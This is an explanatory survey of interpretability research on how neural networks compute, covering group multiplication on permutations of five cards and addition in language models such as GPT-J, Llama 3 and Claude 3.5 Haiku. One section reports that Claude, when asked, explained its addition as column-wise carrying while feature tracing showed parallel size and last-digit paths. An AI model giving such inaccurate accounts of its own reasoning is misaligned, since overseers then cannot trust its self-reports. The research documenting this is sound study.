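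In the standard representation, this trace is the number of cards that *ab* and *c* move to the same place, minus 1. It is 4 for the right answer and at most 2 for any wrong answer, because a wrong answer puts at least two cards in the wrong place.

The team gave four lines of evidence from one S5 network:

- **Logits.** They correlated with the traces for the standard representation (0.77) and the sign (0.51), and with no others. These two patterns explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits, and the loss fell by 70% when the team kept only them.
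- **Lookup tables.** Each table could have used 120 independent directions. It used 17, one for each of the 16 entries of a standard matrix and one for the sign.
- **Neurons.** 119 neurons dealt only with the standard representation and 7 only with the sign, while the other 2 never fired. The team could recover the standard matrix of *ab* almost exactly from the neurons' outputs.
- **Ablations.** Removing the part of those outputs that carries this matrix raised the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. Removing the parts that carry the separate matrices for *a* and *b* changed nothing.

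Step 2 is the weak point. Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices normally takes 64 multiplications of numbers, but these neurons can only add and apply ReLU. Chughtai and colleagues worked out how ReLU could multiply the 1 × 1 sign matrices, but not the larger ones. In the standard neurons, the matrix of the product accounted for only 11% of the variance.

### The coset account

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, started from this result and trained 128 networks on S5 and 100 on S6, the permutations of six cards. They changed their minds about the algorithm after plotting the values that one neuron received from the left permutation. The plot showed only a few distinct values, each corresponding to one coset of a 20-member subgroup. Nearly all the other neurons behaved similarly, but with various subgroups.

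The sign neurons are the simplest. In one of them, the left permutation contributes +1 if it is even and −1 if it is odd, while the right permutation contributes −1 if it is even and +1 if it is odd. If both are even or both are odd, the contributions cancel to 0. If the left is even and the right is odd, the product is odd and the sum is 2, so the neuron fires. If the left is odd and the right is even, the product is also odd, but the sum is −2, which ReLU turns into 0. This neuron therefore detects only half of the odd products, and another neuron has to detect the rest.

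Most neurons deal with more specific facts, such as whether the product *xy* moves a card from place 5 to place 1. Since *y* acts first, it moves the card from place 5 to some place *k*. The card ends in place 1 only if *x* then moves it there from *k*. One of the neurons that Stander and colleagues describe uses these values:

| Place *k* | Left value if *x* moves a card from *k* to 1 | Right value if *y* moves a card from 5 to *k* |
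|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −4 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −2 | 2 |
| 5 | −4 | 4 |

Suppose *y* moves the card in place 5 to place 2, which contributes −2. If *x* moves the card in place 2 to place 1, it contributes 2 and the sum is 0. If *x* instead leaves the card in place 1 where it is, the sum is 4 − 2 = 2 and the neuron fires. So when this neuron fires, the card from place 5 has not ended in place 1, and the neuron favours answers consistent with that. When it doesn't fire, the card may or may not have ended in place 1, because 10 of the 25 combinations give a negative sum, which ReLU turns into 0. A neuron with all the signs reversed would fire for those 10.

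There are 25 facts of this kind, one for each starting place and destination. Together they identify the product by elimination.

### Testing the coset account

To measure how well a neuron fits a subgroup, the team added up the variance of its values within each of the subgroup's cosets and divided by its total variance. They did this for every subgroup and kept the best match. Over 99.2% of neurons scored below 1, and the vast majority of those scored below 10⁻⁶, so their values were almost constant on each coset.

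When the researchers removed the neurons that scored 1 or more, 126 of the 128 S5 networks kept their accuracy, and the other two fell to 99% and 98%. This is a mild test because it removes only about one neuron per network. A stricter cutoff of 10⁻⁵ removed 24 of the 128 neurons in the median network, and median accuracy was still 100%.

The team also altered the networks to test the cancellation between left and right values. Flipping the sign of one side's values, which should break the cancellation, cut accuracy to 0%, while accuracy stayed at 100% when both signs were flipped. They then replaced ReLU with the absolute value, which lets a single neuron respond to positive and negative sums alike, and the loss fell from 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. The representation account did not predict this improvement.

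But the interventions do not show that a network uses cosets. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, repeated them on networks that add modulo 53, which can't use exact cosets because 53 is prime. The results were much the same. Flipping one side gave 0% accuracy, flipping both gave 99.7%, and taking the absolute value cut the loss from 0.071 to 0.0045.

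### Why the early evidence fitted both accounts

The 25 facts in the coset account are the 25 entries of the product's 5 × 5 matrix. A network that collects these facts therefore contains the matrix, and researchers who look for the matrix can find it even if the network never multiplies matrices.

The same is true of single neurons. The right values in the table depend only on where *y* moves the card from place 5, so they are a weighted sum of the entries in one column of the matrix for *y*. Because they also add up to zero, they have no constant part and contain only the standard representation. This coset neuron would therefore count as a standard neuron in the analysis by Chughtai and colleagues.

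The correlation between logits and traces fits both accounts too. If a network gives higher scores to answers that share more cosets with *ab*, an answer's score rises with the number of cards it puts in the same place as *ab* does, which is the trace plus 1. Stander and colleagues found no evidence of matrix multiplication beyond the sign, and concluded that the correlation with traces was a by-product of counting cosets.

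Their own account was also incomplete. It requires the left and right values to cancel when they should, but many sets of numbers meet that requirement, and some would leave wrong answers too close to the correct one. It also doesn't explain why each neuron uses only one representation. Functions that are constant on cosets can mix several, and for many subgroups of S5 they usually do.

### A finite set of vectors

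Wu and colleagues examined which combination of matrix entries each neuron uses. For the standard representation, a neuron could have 16 independent coefficients for each input, but they found that each set of 16 reduced to two vectors. The first vector was nearly the same for all the neurons of a representation. The second vectors fell into a few tight clusters, and the group's matrices mapped the centres of these clusters onto one another.

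With four cards, the standard matrices are 3 × 3 and describe the rotations and reflections that map a regular tetrahedron onto itself. Each permutation of the cards is also a permutation of the tetrahedron's four corners. The team extracted such a tetrahedron from the weights of a network trained on four cards. With five cards, five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions take the place of the four corners. Wu and colleagues call such a set of vectors a ρ-set, after the Greek letter mathematicians use for a representation.

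The ρ-set account explains where the numbers in the table come from. The neurons share a vector that gives a direction, and each of the five corners has a height along it. The heights must add up to zero because the corners balance around the centre, and 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 are one possible set. A full circuit has 25 neurons, one for each pair of starting place and destination, all using the same heights. Each neuron lowers the logits of answers that make the move it tests for and raises the other logits a quarter as much.

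These weights are enough to find the product. Any possible answer makes five moves, one for each card, and five neurons test for them. The answer's logit is a constant minus an amount proportional to the total output of those five neurons. For the right answer, all five output zero. A wrong answer mismatches some of the heights, but the five differences always add up to zero, so at least one must be positive. If the answer swaps the places with heights 4 and 2, for example, the differences are 2 and −2. ReLU sets the −2 to zero, but the 2 still lowers the answer's logit. The circuit therefore works without a reversed copy of each neuron.

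Wu and colleagues proved that a neuron's values have the ρ-set form exactly when they use a single representation and are constant on cosets. Each earlier team had found one of these two properties, but neither had found the relation between different neurons, which determines how the circuit gets the answer.

The account also explains an unexpected result from 2023. Chughtai and colleagues had expected networks to prefer representations with small matrices, but their networks learned the standard representation much more often than the "standard-sign" one, even though both have 4 × 4 matrices. The smallest ρ-set has 5 vectors for the standard representation, so a complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons. For standard-sign, it has 10 vectors, and a complete circuit needs at least 100. How often the networks learned each representation followed the size of its smallest ρ-set, not the size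 of its matrices.

### Compact proofs

Wu and colleagues checked how much of the network their account explains by turning it into a compact proof, using a method that one of them, Jason Gross, had earlier developed with others. Such a proof guarantees that the network gets at least a certain share of inputs right. Running the network on all 14,400 input pairs gives the exact share but requires no understanding of how it works. Researchers who understand the network should be able to get a good guarantee with less computation.

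Their program first builds an idealised network that follows the ρ-set account exactly. The correct answer leads the others by the same margin for every pair in this network, so one run is enough to find it. For each pair, the program then calculates a limit on how far the real network's logits can differ from the ideal ones. If the margin is larger than this limit, the real network must be right on that pair. A wrong explanation can't produce a false guarantee, because the real network would differ too much from the ideal one.

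The team tried this on 100 networks trained on S5. The program guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of them, but could guarantee nothing for about half. It took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every pair. These times leave out the work of finding the vectors in each network.

A similar program based on the coset account could not guarantee accuracy above 0% for any network. This is weaker evidence against the account than it may seem, because the program had to use worst-case values wherever the account doesn't specify numbers. Wu and colleagues also concede that some of their assumptions may have been too pessimistic. They did not build a program for the representation account, which doesn't explain the ReLU step.

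The ρ-set program failed on some networks, and when the researchers inspected the networks, they found that 45% departed from the account. In some, the neurons of one circuit did not share a direction. These networks also had higher losses and larger weights, perhaps because training had settled on a poorer solution. Others lacked some of the neurons needed for a full circuit. All 100 networks had the properties that the two earlier teams had reported, so those properties could not distinguish the networks the team understood from the ones it didn't. The account fits even fewer networks on some other groups. For example, 78% of the networks trained on the 60 even permutations of five cards departed from it.

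### What training should produce

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, studied the training process instead of a finished network. They proved that, for any finite group and almost any random starting point, training drives each neuron to a single irreducible representation (together with its complex conjugate, where that differs). The neuron's coefficients also reduce to a pair of vectors for each input and for the output, and the output coefficients line up with the product of the input ones. The theorem gives a reason for this pattern, which Wu and colleagues had observed in trained networks.

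The theorem covers a simplified case. The neurons square their input instead of applying ReLU, the network trains on the whole multiplication table, and the proof relies on an approximation that holds while the logits are small. He and colleagues proved that the finished network is always right for certain groups in which the order of multiplication doesn't matter, but they did not prove this for other groups, including S5. They also did not derive the finite sets of vectors on which the ρ-set account depends.

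The most common representations in their experiments differed from those in the earlier ones. In very wide networks trained on permutations of four cards, representations with larger matrices were more common, because a random starting point gives them a larger share of each neuron. None of the 50 S5 networks in the 2023 experiments learned the largest representation, which has 6 × 6 matrices. Width may be part of the reason, since a complete ρ-set circuit for that representation needs at least 400 neurons and those networks had 128.

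## How do language models represent numbers?

Language models learn some arithmetic from training on ordinary text, which contains numbers such as prices, dates and scores. They receive text as tokens, which are chunks from a fixed vocabulary. Meta's Llama 3 models have a separate token for every whole number from 0 to 999, so they receive "36" as one arbitrary symbol. The symbol itself doesn't show that 36 follows 35 or ends in a 6.

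The best-supported account of how language models represent numbers combines a line with several circles. The line is a direction in a model's activations along which larger numbers lie further out. There is also evidence for the two natural guesses, that a model places numbers on such a line or that it stores their written digits, such as the 3 and 6 in 36.

### The number line

*Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (2024) trained probes to read the logarithm of a number from a model's activations. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2025) reports that the probes' estimates correlate strongly with the true values but are seldom exactly right. Kantamneni and Tegmark also found a linear representation of numbers in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. After its first layer, the first principal component of the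 activations rises almost in proportion to the number from 0 to 99. It jumps at 100, so the model seems to represent three-digit numbers in a different region of activation space.

Positions on a line are a poor basis for exact addition, because a little noise can turn 36 into 37. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line very closely to GPT-J's activations (R² = 0.997). They then added numbers by adding their positions on this line and taking the nearest number. For answers below 100, this method was right less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J was right more than 80% of the time.

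### Written digits

Models' mistakes are also evidence against the idea that they represent numbers as positions on a line. When Levy and Geva gave Llama 3 8B sums of seven numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. If the model stored the total as a noisy position on a line, most wrong answers should be off by a little. Across sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of wrong answers had a single wrong digit, often not the last one.

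The researchers also asked the model which of two numbers is larger, using pairs that differ in one digit. If the model represented numbers as points on a line, 121 and 122 should be much harder to tell apart than 121 and 221. But the model was wrong on 8% of pairs that differ in the hundreds digit, compared with 6% for the units and 3% for the tens.

Levy and Geva then trained probes that place each digit on a circle with ten positions. On numbers outside the training set, the probes got every digit right 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. Mistral reads numbers one digit at a time, so the Llama result is more surprising. Accuracy was 67% and 72% in base 5, and below 20% in the other bases. *Close enough?* (2026) mentions a related finding by Baeumel and colleagues that models use separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds even when a three-digit number is one token.

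To test whether Llama uses these circles, Levy and Geva gave it prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and moved one digit to the opposite side of its circle. Moving the tens digit should change the 7 to a 2, making the answer 325. The model gave exactly the predicted answer only 10–15% of the time, depending on the digit, though about half of its answers were close. Edits along a linear direction worked less than 1% of the time. The circles therefore affect the answer, but the researchers suggest the model may also store the number in other ways, or may have passed some information on before the edit.

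### Waves in a fine-tuned GPT-2

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024), Zhou, Fu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, on sums of two numbers up to 260, until it got 99.74% of new sums right. They then measured how much each attention and MLP layer raised the logit of every possible answer, and split these contributions into waves. Waves with periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 stood out, as did some with very long periods.

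For 15 + 93 = 108, the wave of period 2 peaks at all even numbers, and the wave of period 10 peaks at 98, 108, 118 and so on. The long waves are highest near 108. No single wave identifies the answer, but their sum is highest at 108. The modular addition networks also added up several waves, but ordinary sums don't wrap around, so this model needs the long waves to determine roughly how large the answer is.

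The team tested this by removing the long or the short waves from the layers' outputs. The table shows the model's accuracy afterwards.

| Waves removed | From attention | From MLP layers | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Short | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The MLP layers mainly supply the size of the answer, while attention does more to supply the remainders. The model's errors fit this division. Without long waves in the MLP layers, it was off by 10, 50 or 100 but still got the last digit right. Without short waves in attention, it was off by less than 6.

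This model was specially trained to do addition. GPT-J and another open model, Phi-2, produced similar waves without that training, with only four worked examples in the prompt. Most of their wrong answers (93% for GPT-J) were off by a multiple of 10, as one would expect if the short waves are more reliable than the long ones.

The waves seem to come from the original training on text. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL on addition from scratch, it reached only 94.44% accuracy and showed no waves. A smaller GPT-2 trained from scratch reached 53.95%, but this rose to 100% when they gave it the number embeddings (the starting vectors for each token) of a model already trained on text.

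### The helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark put the line and the circles together and tested the result on models with no special training in addition. They used all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1-8B 98.0%. Their proposal is that the activations for a number *a* are a weighted combination of nine quantities:

*a*, cos(2π*a*/2), sin(2π*a*/2), cos(2π*a*/5), sin(2π*a*/5), cos(2π*a*/10), sin(2π*a*/10), cos(2π*a*/100), sin(2π*a*/100)

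With one circle, a point that goes round as it moves along the line traces a helix, like the thread of a screw. Here four circles share one line, and the paper calls this a generalized helix. It encodes 36 as follows:

| Part | Angle | Value for 36 | What it records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | – | 36 | size |
| Period 2 | 0° | (1, 0) | even |
| Period 5 | 72° | (0.31, 0.95) | remainder 1 after division by 5 |
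| Period 10 | 216° | (−0.81, −0.59) | last digit 6 |
| Period 100 | 129.6° | (−0.64, 0.77) | place between 0 and 99 |

This is close to the digit account. The circle of period 10 is the same as Levy and Geva's circle for the units digit. Their circle for the tens digit would put the 3 of 36 at 108 degrees, not far from the 129.6 degrees at which the circle of period 100 puts 36. The angle on the circle of period 100 changes slightly with every number, while the angle on their tens-digit circle changes only every ten numbers.

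The researchers chose periods 2, 5 and 10 because these stood out when they split GPT-J's activations into waves. The peak at period 2 disappeared when they analysed 361 numbers instead of 360, which they list as a limitation. They added period 100 partly because people count in tens. The choice of periods therefore needed a separate test.

To fit the helix at each layer, they recorded the residual stream at the first number's token and reduced it to 100 principal components. They then used linear regression to find the weights that best predict those components from the nine quantities. These weights give an artificial activation for every number.

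They tested these with activation patching. They ran GPT-J on a sum with a different first number, replaced that number's activation with an artificial one for *a*, and measured how much the logit of the correct answer for *a* rose. For comparison, they also patched in the full original activation, its first nine principal components, the circles without the line, and a degree-nine polynomial, which can represent a bent number line. The table shows the average effect at the best layer.

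| Task | Full activation | Helix | Circles only | Principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* + *b* | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| *a* − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| *a* modulo 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| *a* ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| *a* × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| solve *x* − *a* = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

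For addition, the helix recovers 86% of the full effect, while nine principal components recover only 74%, even though they capture as much variance as any nine directions can. The helix therefore better isolates the part of the activation that matters for the sum. In two controls, the helix still beat the principal components on numbers left out of the fit, and it had no effect when the researchers shuffled the order of the numbers before fitting, which shows that its nine quantities can't fit arbitrary data.

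The line adds little to the circles (7.21 against 6.83), so addition doesn't mainly depend on the direction most visible in the principal components. Size may still matter, because every number from 0 to 99 has its own place on the circle of period 100.

The helix does worse than the principal components on the last three tasks. GPT-J only has to repeat the number in the last one, so its activations must contain something useful about numbers that the helix leaves out.

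### From two helices to the sum

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J, which has 28 layers numbered from 0, adds in three steps after it has encoded both numbers:

1. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9–14, copy the helices for *a* and *b* to the last token, where the model has to produce its answer.
2. MLP layers 14–18 use them to build a helix for *a* + *b*.
3. MLP layers 19–27 read that helix and raise the logit of the answer.

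Patching just 20 of the 448 attention heads had 84% of the effect of patching them all, and 11 of these 20 mainly copy the helices for the two numbers being added. At the last token, a helix for the sum was a good substitute for the real activation. In some layers it worked better than 27 principal components, although the helix uses only nine quantities.

The team also found that about 1% of the neurons were enough for GPT-J to answer 80% of the test prompts correctly when they fixed all the others at their average values. The inputs to these neurons rise and fall in waves, mostly as *a* and *b* change separately up to layer 18 and mostly as *a* + *b* changes after that. When the team replaced the inputs with fitted waves, the model kept roughly three quarters of its performance.

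GPT-J's mistakes fit this account. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% are 10 too low and 27.9% are 10 too high. Two numbers 10 apart share a point on the circles of period 2, 5 and 10, and only the line and the circle of period 100 separate them. The researchers first suspected failed carries, but answers that were 10 too low were not significantly more likely to involve a carry. They concluded that the errors probably arise when the model reads out the sum's helix.

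### Is it the clock algorithm?

Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that language models add with the clock algorithm, which turns numbers into angles and adds the angles. Their experiments show that GPT-J has a helix representing the sum at the last token and uses it, but they only infer that the model builds this helix with the clock algorithm. They suspect that the MLP layers use the clock's trigonometric identities, but write that they "do not know the exact mechanism" and could not isolate that computation.

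The sum's helix can't settle this by itself, because different methods can produce it. A pizza network also ends up with the wave for *a* + *b*, but gets there by averaging two points and doubling an angle. Kantamneni and Tegmark bring up the pizza algorithm themselves and allow that the clock may be one method among several. (Other researchers describe the neurons involved as many partial rules.)

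The evidence is weakest for Llama 3.1-8B, the best of the three at addition. The helix for *a* worked well, but the helix for the sum had less effect than in the other two models. Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama probably uses a modified algorithm, perhaps because it has gated MLP layers, in which each neuron multiplies two signals.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, later found 28 neurons in layer 18 of this model that perform much of its addition. Removing them cut the model's accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while removing all the other neurons in that layer's MLP cut it only to 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each neuron contributes an arrow on the circle for its period, and the arrows in a group add up to one that points to the sum's position on that circle.

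This is good evidence that Llama computes the sum separately on each circle, and it identifies the neurons that do so. But it doesn't show that Llama uses the clock's formula. A gated neuron could compute the clock's products directly if one of its signals depended only on *a* and the other only on *b*, but in plain addition, both signals of all 28 neurons depend on both numbers.

### Where the circles come from

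Periodic number codes may arise without any arithmetic. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings of every language model they examined, and in older word embeddings such as GloVe. The same peaks appear in counts of how often each number occurs in text, presumably because people write round numbers more often.

A network's number embeddings can have a peak at period 10 even when a linear probe cannot recover the last digit from them. Fu and colleagues trained several networks with about 300 million parameters on the same text and tested how well a probe could recover that digit. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, a transformer scored 85. An LSTM, an older type of network, scored about 0 despite having a larger peak.

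They also proved that some power at a period is necessary but not sufficient for such a probe to work. On a plain number line, for example, numbers ending in 7 are on average one step further along than numbers ending in 6, so the line has some power at period 10. But each group is spread over the whole line, so no linear probe can separate them. Fu and colleagues criticise earlier papers, including the one by Zhou and colleagues, for inferring too much from peaks. The criticism is fair where peaks are the only evidence, but it doesn't undermine the filtering and patching experiments, which changed the models' answers.

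Whether a model learns a usable code for numbers depends on the context in which they appear. When Fu and colleagues replaced every number in the training text with a random one, while preserving how often each number appeared overall, the peaks remained but the probes' accuracy fell to chance. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) derives similar waves for sequences such as years from how often the words occur together.

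Training on arithmetic can also produce the circles, depending on how numbers are split into tokens. In networks that Fu and colleagues trained only on addition, usable circles reliably appeared when the numbers were long enough to need several tokens. In that case, the network has to get each three-digit chunk right modulo 1,000. When every number was a single token, the outcome varied with the random starting point and the training method. This may be why the GPT-2 models that learned single-token sums from scratch had no waves.

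### How widely models share them

In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) built a probe out of sine and cosine waves. It decoded exact values from number embeddings almost perfectly in most of the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models they tested, and was consistently more accurate than linear probes. In the smallest Llama 3 model, it failed on only four numbers (0, 4, 977 and 999). When the researchers adjusted those embeddings to fit the wave pattern, the model's error rate on additions involving them fell from 17.6% to 13.0%.

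In a follow-up, *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025), Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues compared eight models from the same families and found that all had the same 63 strongest waves. They chose 63 because it was the largest number with perfect agreement, but randomly chosen words overlapped much less. Similar probes also worked on numbers in ordinary sentences, with over 80% accuracy in nearly all cases.

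The wave pattern is not universal, though. Kadlčík and colleagues found little of it in OLMo 2 32B, which still got only 0.05% of additions wrong. The follow-up excluded models with more than 30 billion parameters, including this one. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) tested newer open models on a counting task. It found that circles of period 10 were readable but that, with one exception, periodic and digit codes did not affect the answer.

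Most of this evidence also concerns numbers of up to three digits. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, had Qwen3-4B add three ten-digit numbers and examined its last layer as it wrote each digit of the answer. The activations formed ten clusters, one for each possible digit, and each cluster split further according to the carry from the columns to the right. In 123 + 392 + 136, for example, the tens and units columns add up to 151, or 1.51 hundreds, so the carry into the hundreds is 1. They propose that the model estimates this 1.51 with some noise and rounds down, which would explain why its errors are most common when the true value is close to a whole number. These clusters were found in the last layer, just before the model chooses a digit, so earlier layers could still use circles.

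## Do language models add with one procedure or with many partial rules?

Researchers disagree about how language models add. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) sorts their work into two camps, one that finds an algorithm in these models and one that finds a "bag of heuristics", like the many partial rules in Othello-GPT. These camps differ slightly from the two natural guesses, which are that a model uses the school method of adding columns from right to left and carrying, or that it has memorised a huge number of sums.

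The neurons that matter most for arithmetic respond to broad patterns in the numbers, which doesn't fit well with a table of memorised sums. They also compute the size of the answer and its last digit at the same time, whereas the school method gets the last digit first.

### Neurons that follow simple rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J without training them further. They used short prompts for all four basic operations, such as "226 − 68 =", and kept only those that the model answered correctly.

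To find the circuit, the researchers applied activation patching to one attention head or MLP layer at a time, using an unrelated prompt such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how far the probabilities shifted from the original answer, 158, towards 38. In Llama 3 8B, only a few heads had much effect. Each of these copies information about one of the numbers, or about the operator, to the equals sign. The MLP layers from layer 16 onward then produce the answer at that position.

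The researchers tested this circuit by setting everything outside it to its average value. The circuit scored 0.96 for "faithfulness", on a scale where the whole model scores 1 and a model with every part averaged out scores 0. The score depends on the logit of the right answer divided by the highest logit, so a right answer in a close second place counts almost as much as one in first place. A score of 0.96 therefore doesn't mean that the circuit gets 96% of answers right.

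In each of the later MLP layers, 200 neurons (about 1.5% of the layer) were enough to keep the score high. The researchers plotted how strongly each of these neurons fires for every pair of numbers, and many plots showed simple shapes. Some neurons fire when one of the numbers, or the result, lies in a certain range. Others respond to a remainder, such as whether the first number is even, or to a pattern of digits.

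A program then compared the inputs that most activate each neuron with the inputs that each rule covers. If the two sets overlapped by more than 60%, the program counted the neuron as following the rule. For each operation, 91% of the 3,200 top neurons in Llama 3 8B matched at least one rule. The cutoff allows fairly loose matches. The researchers also acknowledge that they could define only rules that people can recognise.

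### How partial rules single out 158

Nikankin and colleagues name two rules that apply to "226 − 68 =". One neuron in layer 24 fires when the result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range. Other neurons fire when the first number is even. This alone doesn't favour any answer, since subtracting from an even number can give an odd or an even result. But if another neuron fires because 68 is also even, a later neuron can combine the two signals and raise the logits of all even numbers.

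The table adds two invented rules to show how such a system can reach a single answer.

| Answer | Between 150 and 180 | Even | Remainder 3 after division by 5 | Between 140 and 165 | Rules satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 148 | no | yes | yes | yes | 3 |
| 153 | yes | no | yes | yes | 3 |
| **158** | yes | yes | yes | yes | **4** |
| 160 | yes | yes | no | yes | 3 |
| 168 | yes | yes | yes | no | 3 |

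Only 158 satisfies all four rules, so it gets the highest total if each rule counts equally. Without the last rule, 158 would tie with 168 and 178. Most of GPT-J's wrong answers in addition are off by exactly 10, as 168 would be here.

### Removing the rules

If the model works this way, switching off the neurons for one rule should mainly hurt the prompts to which that rule applies. Nikankin and colleagues found this for most rules. On prompts that fit the rule, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points from 95%, and it fell less on other prompts. The model still got most answers right, presumably because other rules supported the same answer.

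The researchers also chose neurons separately for each prompt, removing those whose rules fit its numbers and answer. This hurt performance far more than removing the same number of neurons with other rules. This is the better test because it uses only the rules to predict which neurons a prompt depends on.

The model's mistakes were harder to explain. On prompts it answered incorrectly, the neurons whose rules matched the prompt together added slightly less to the logit of the right answer than on prompts it answered correctly. More neurons matched the prompts it got wrong, although the researchers had suspected that fewer would. Some neurons also failed to fire on inputs that their rule should cover.

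Pythia's developers published copies of the model from throughout its training, so Nikankin and colleagues could check whether the rules had replaced an earlier method. They started with the copy from step 23,000 of 143,000, the first that was good at arithmetic, and found no sign of an earlier method. The final set of rules built up gradually, and removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage they tested.

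### Two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported similar rules in Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a different method. Because a single neuron in a large model often responds to several unrelated things, they trained a substitute for the model's MLP layers, made of up to 30 million "features". Only a few hundred features are active at a time, and many have one recognisable trigger. For a given prompt, the researchers could trace which active features raised or lowered the activity of others.

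For 36 + 59, they found two main paths:

- **Size.** Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92.
- **Last digit.** Features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a feature for that pair of endings, which activates one for sums that end in 5.

Later features combine the paths to give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. The model has in effect memorised the table of one-digit sums, as people do, but this method needs no separate carrying step. Adding the tens digits without a carry would give 85, and the estimate of the sum is accurate enough to rule that out.

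The feature for the pair "6 and 9" may seem unnecessary, since a feature could respond directly to the sum. But a feature fires when a weighted sum of its inputs is high enough, and this makes a direct detector impossible. Suppose a feature receives *f*(*a*) from the first number and *g*(*b*) from the second, and fires if the total is positive. To detect sums of 5, it has to fire for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, so *f*(1) + *g*(4) and *f*(2) + *g*(3) must both be positive. Adding these and regrouping gives

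[*f*(1) + *g*(3)] + [*f*(2) + *g*(4)] > 0

At least one of the brackets must then be positive, so the feature also fires for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, even though neither sum is 5. The model therefore needs an intermediate step, which the features for pairs of endings provide.

The researchers tested the two paths by changing activations in the model. When they suppressed the "ends in 6" features, the answer changed from 95 to 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit became 8, as in 9 + 9 = 18. By the same logic, suppressing the "ends in 9" features should have given 92, because 6 + 6 = 12, but the answer was 91. The paths are therefore largely separate, but the account does not predict every result exactly.

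### Sums that nobody wrote down

The feature for 6 and 9 also fires in text that contains no explicit sum. In one example, the model had to predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year is always the volume number plus 1959, so the answer is 36 + 1959 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. The feature also fired in a table of astronomical measurements, where an observation had started at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes, so it ended at minute 45.

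This reuse is good evidence that the model hasn't simply memorised the sums, since few texts would connect volume 36 with an addition problem. Llama models reuse neurons in a similar way. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) looked for rule neurons in three Llama 3 models, using the same calculations written as symbols, Python code and word problems. A core group of these neurons mattered in all three forms and mostly followed the same types of rule in each.

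Some calculations succeeded in one form and failed in another. When the researchers copied the core neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one, they corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction. They conclude that such failures come from the state of the shared neurons rather than from separate circuits. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the copied activations came from late layers, where the answer is already present, so copying them may simply have supplied the right answer.

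### Claude's explanation of its own method

Anthropic's researchers also asked Claude in ordinary words what 36 + 59 is, and then asked how it got the answer. Claude replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. But when the researchers traced the features behind "95" in the same conversation, they found the two parallel paths again.

The researchers attribute the mismatch to training. The model learned to explain addition from texts in which people describe the school method, but it learned to do addition separately, through whatever changes to its weights improved its predictions. This is a single conversation with one model, but it shows that a model can give a plausible explanation that describes a method it didn't use.

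### What the substitute can miss

The evidence from Claude depends on how well the substitute model matches the original. The largest substitute for Claude 3.5 Haiku reproduced the activations with an average error of about 22%, and even one that reproduced them perfectly could compute them through different steps from the original. The method also takes the attention patterns as given, so it cannot explain why an attention head copies information from one position rather than another.

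Researchers can also mislabel features, even in arithmetic, where they could plot every feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. Before making those plots, they had mislabelled the feature for 6 and 9 as "the sum ends in 5". Changing activations in the real model reduces these worries, but the substitute model predicted the effects well only for the next few layers.

Nikankin and colleagues found the same mixture of range rules and remainder rules in the original neurons of other models, so the evidence for it doesn't come only from the substitute.

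### Digit circuits and carrying

Small networks trained only on arithmetic can learn something closer to the school method. *Addition in Four Movements* cites work by Philip Quirke and Fazl Barez that found parallel streams for the different digits. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) notes that their research also identified circuits for carrying and borrowing. It also describes a small transformer trained on multiplication that represents the incoming carry explicitly when the problem is suitably formatted. According to that paper, this is consistent with the findings in language models, because ordinary text never forced those models to carry systematically.

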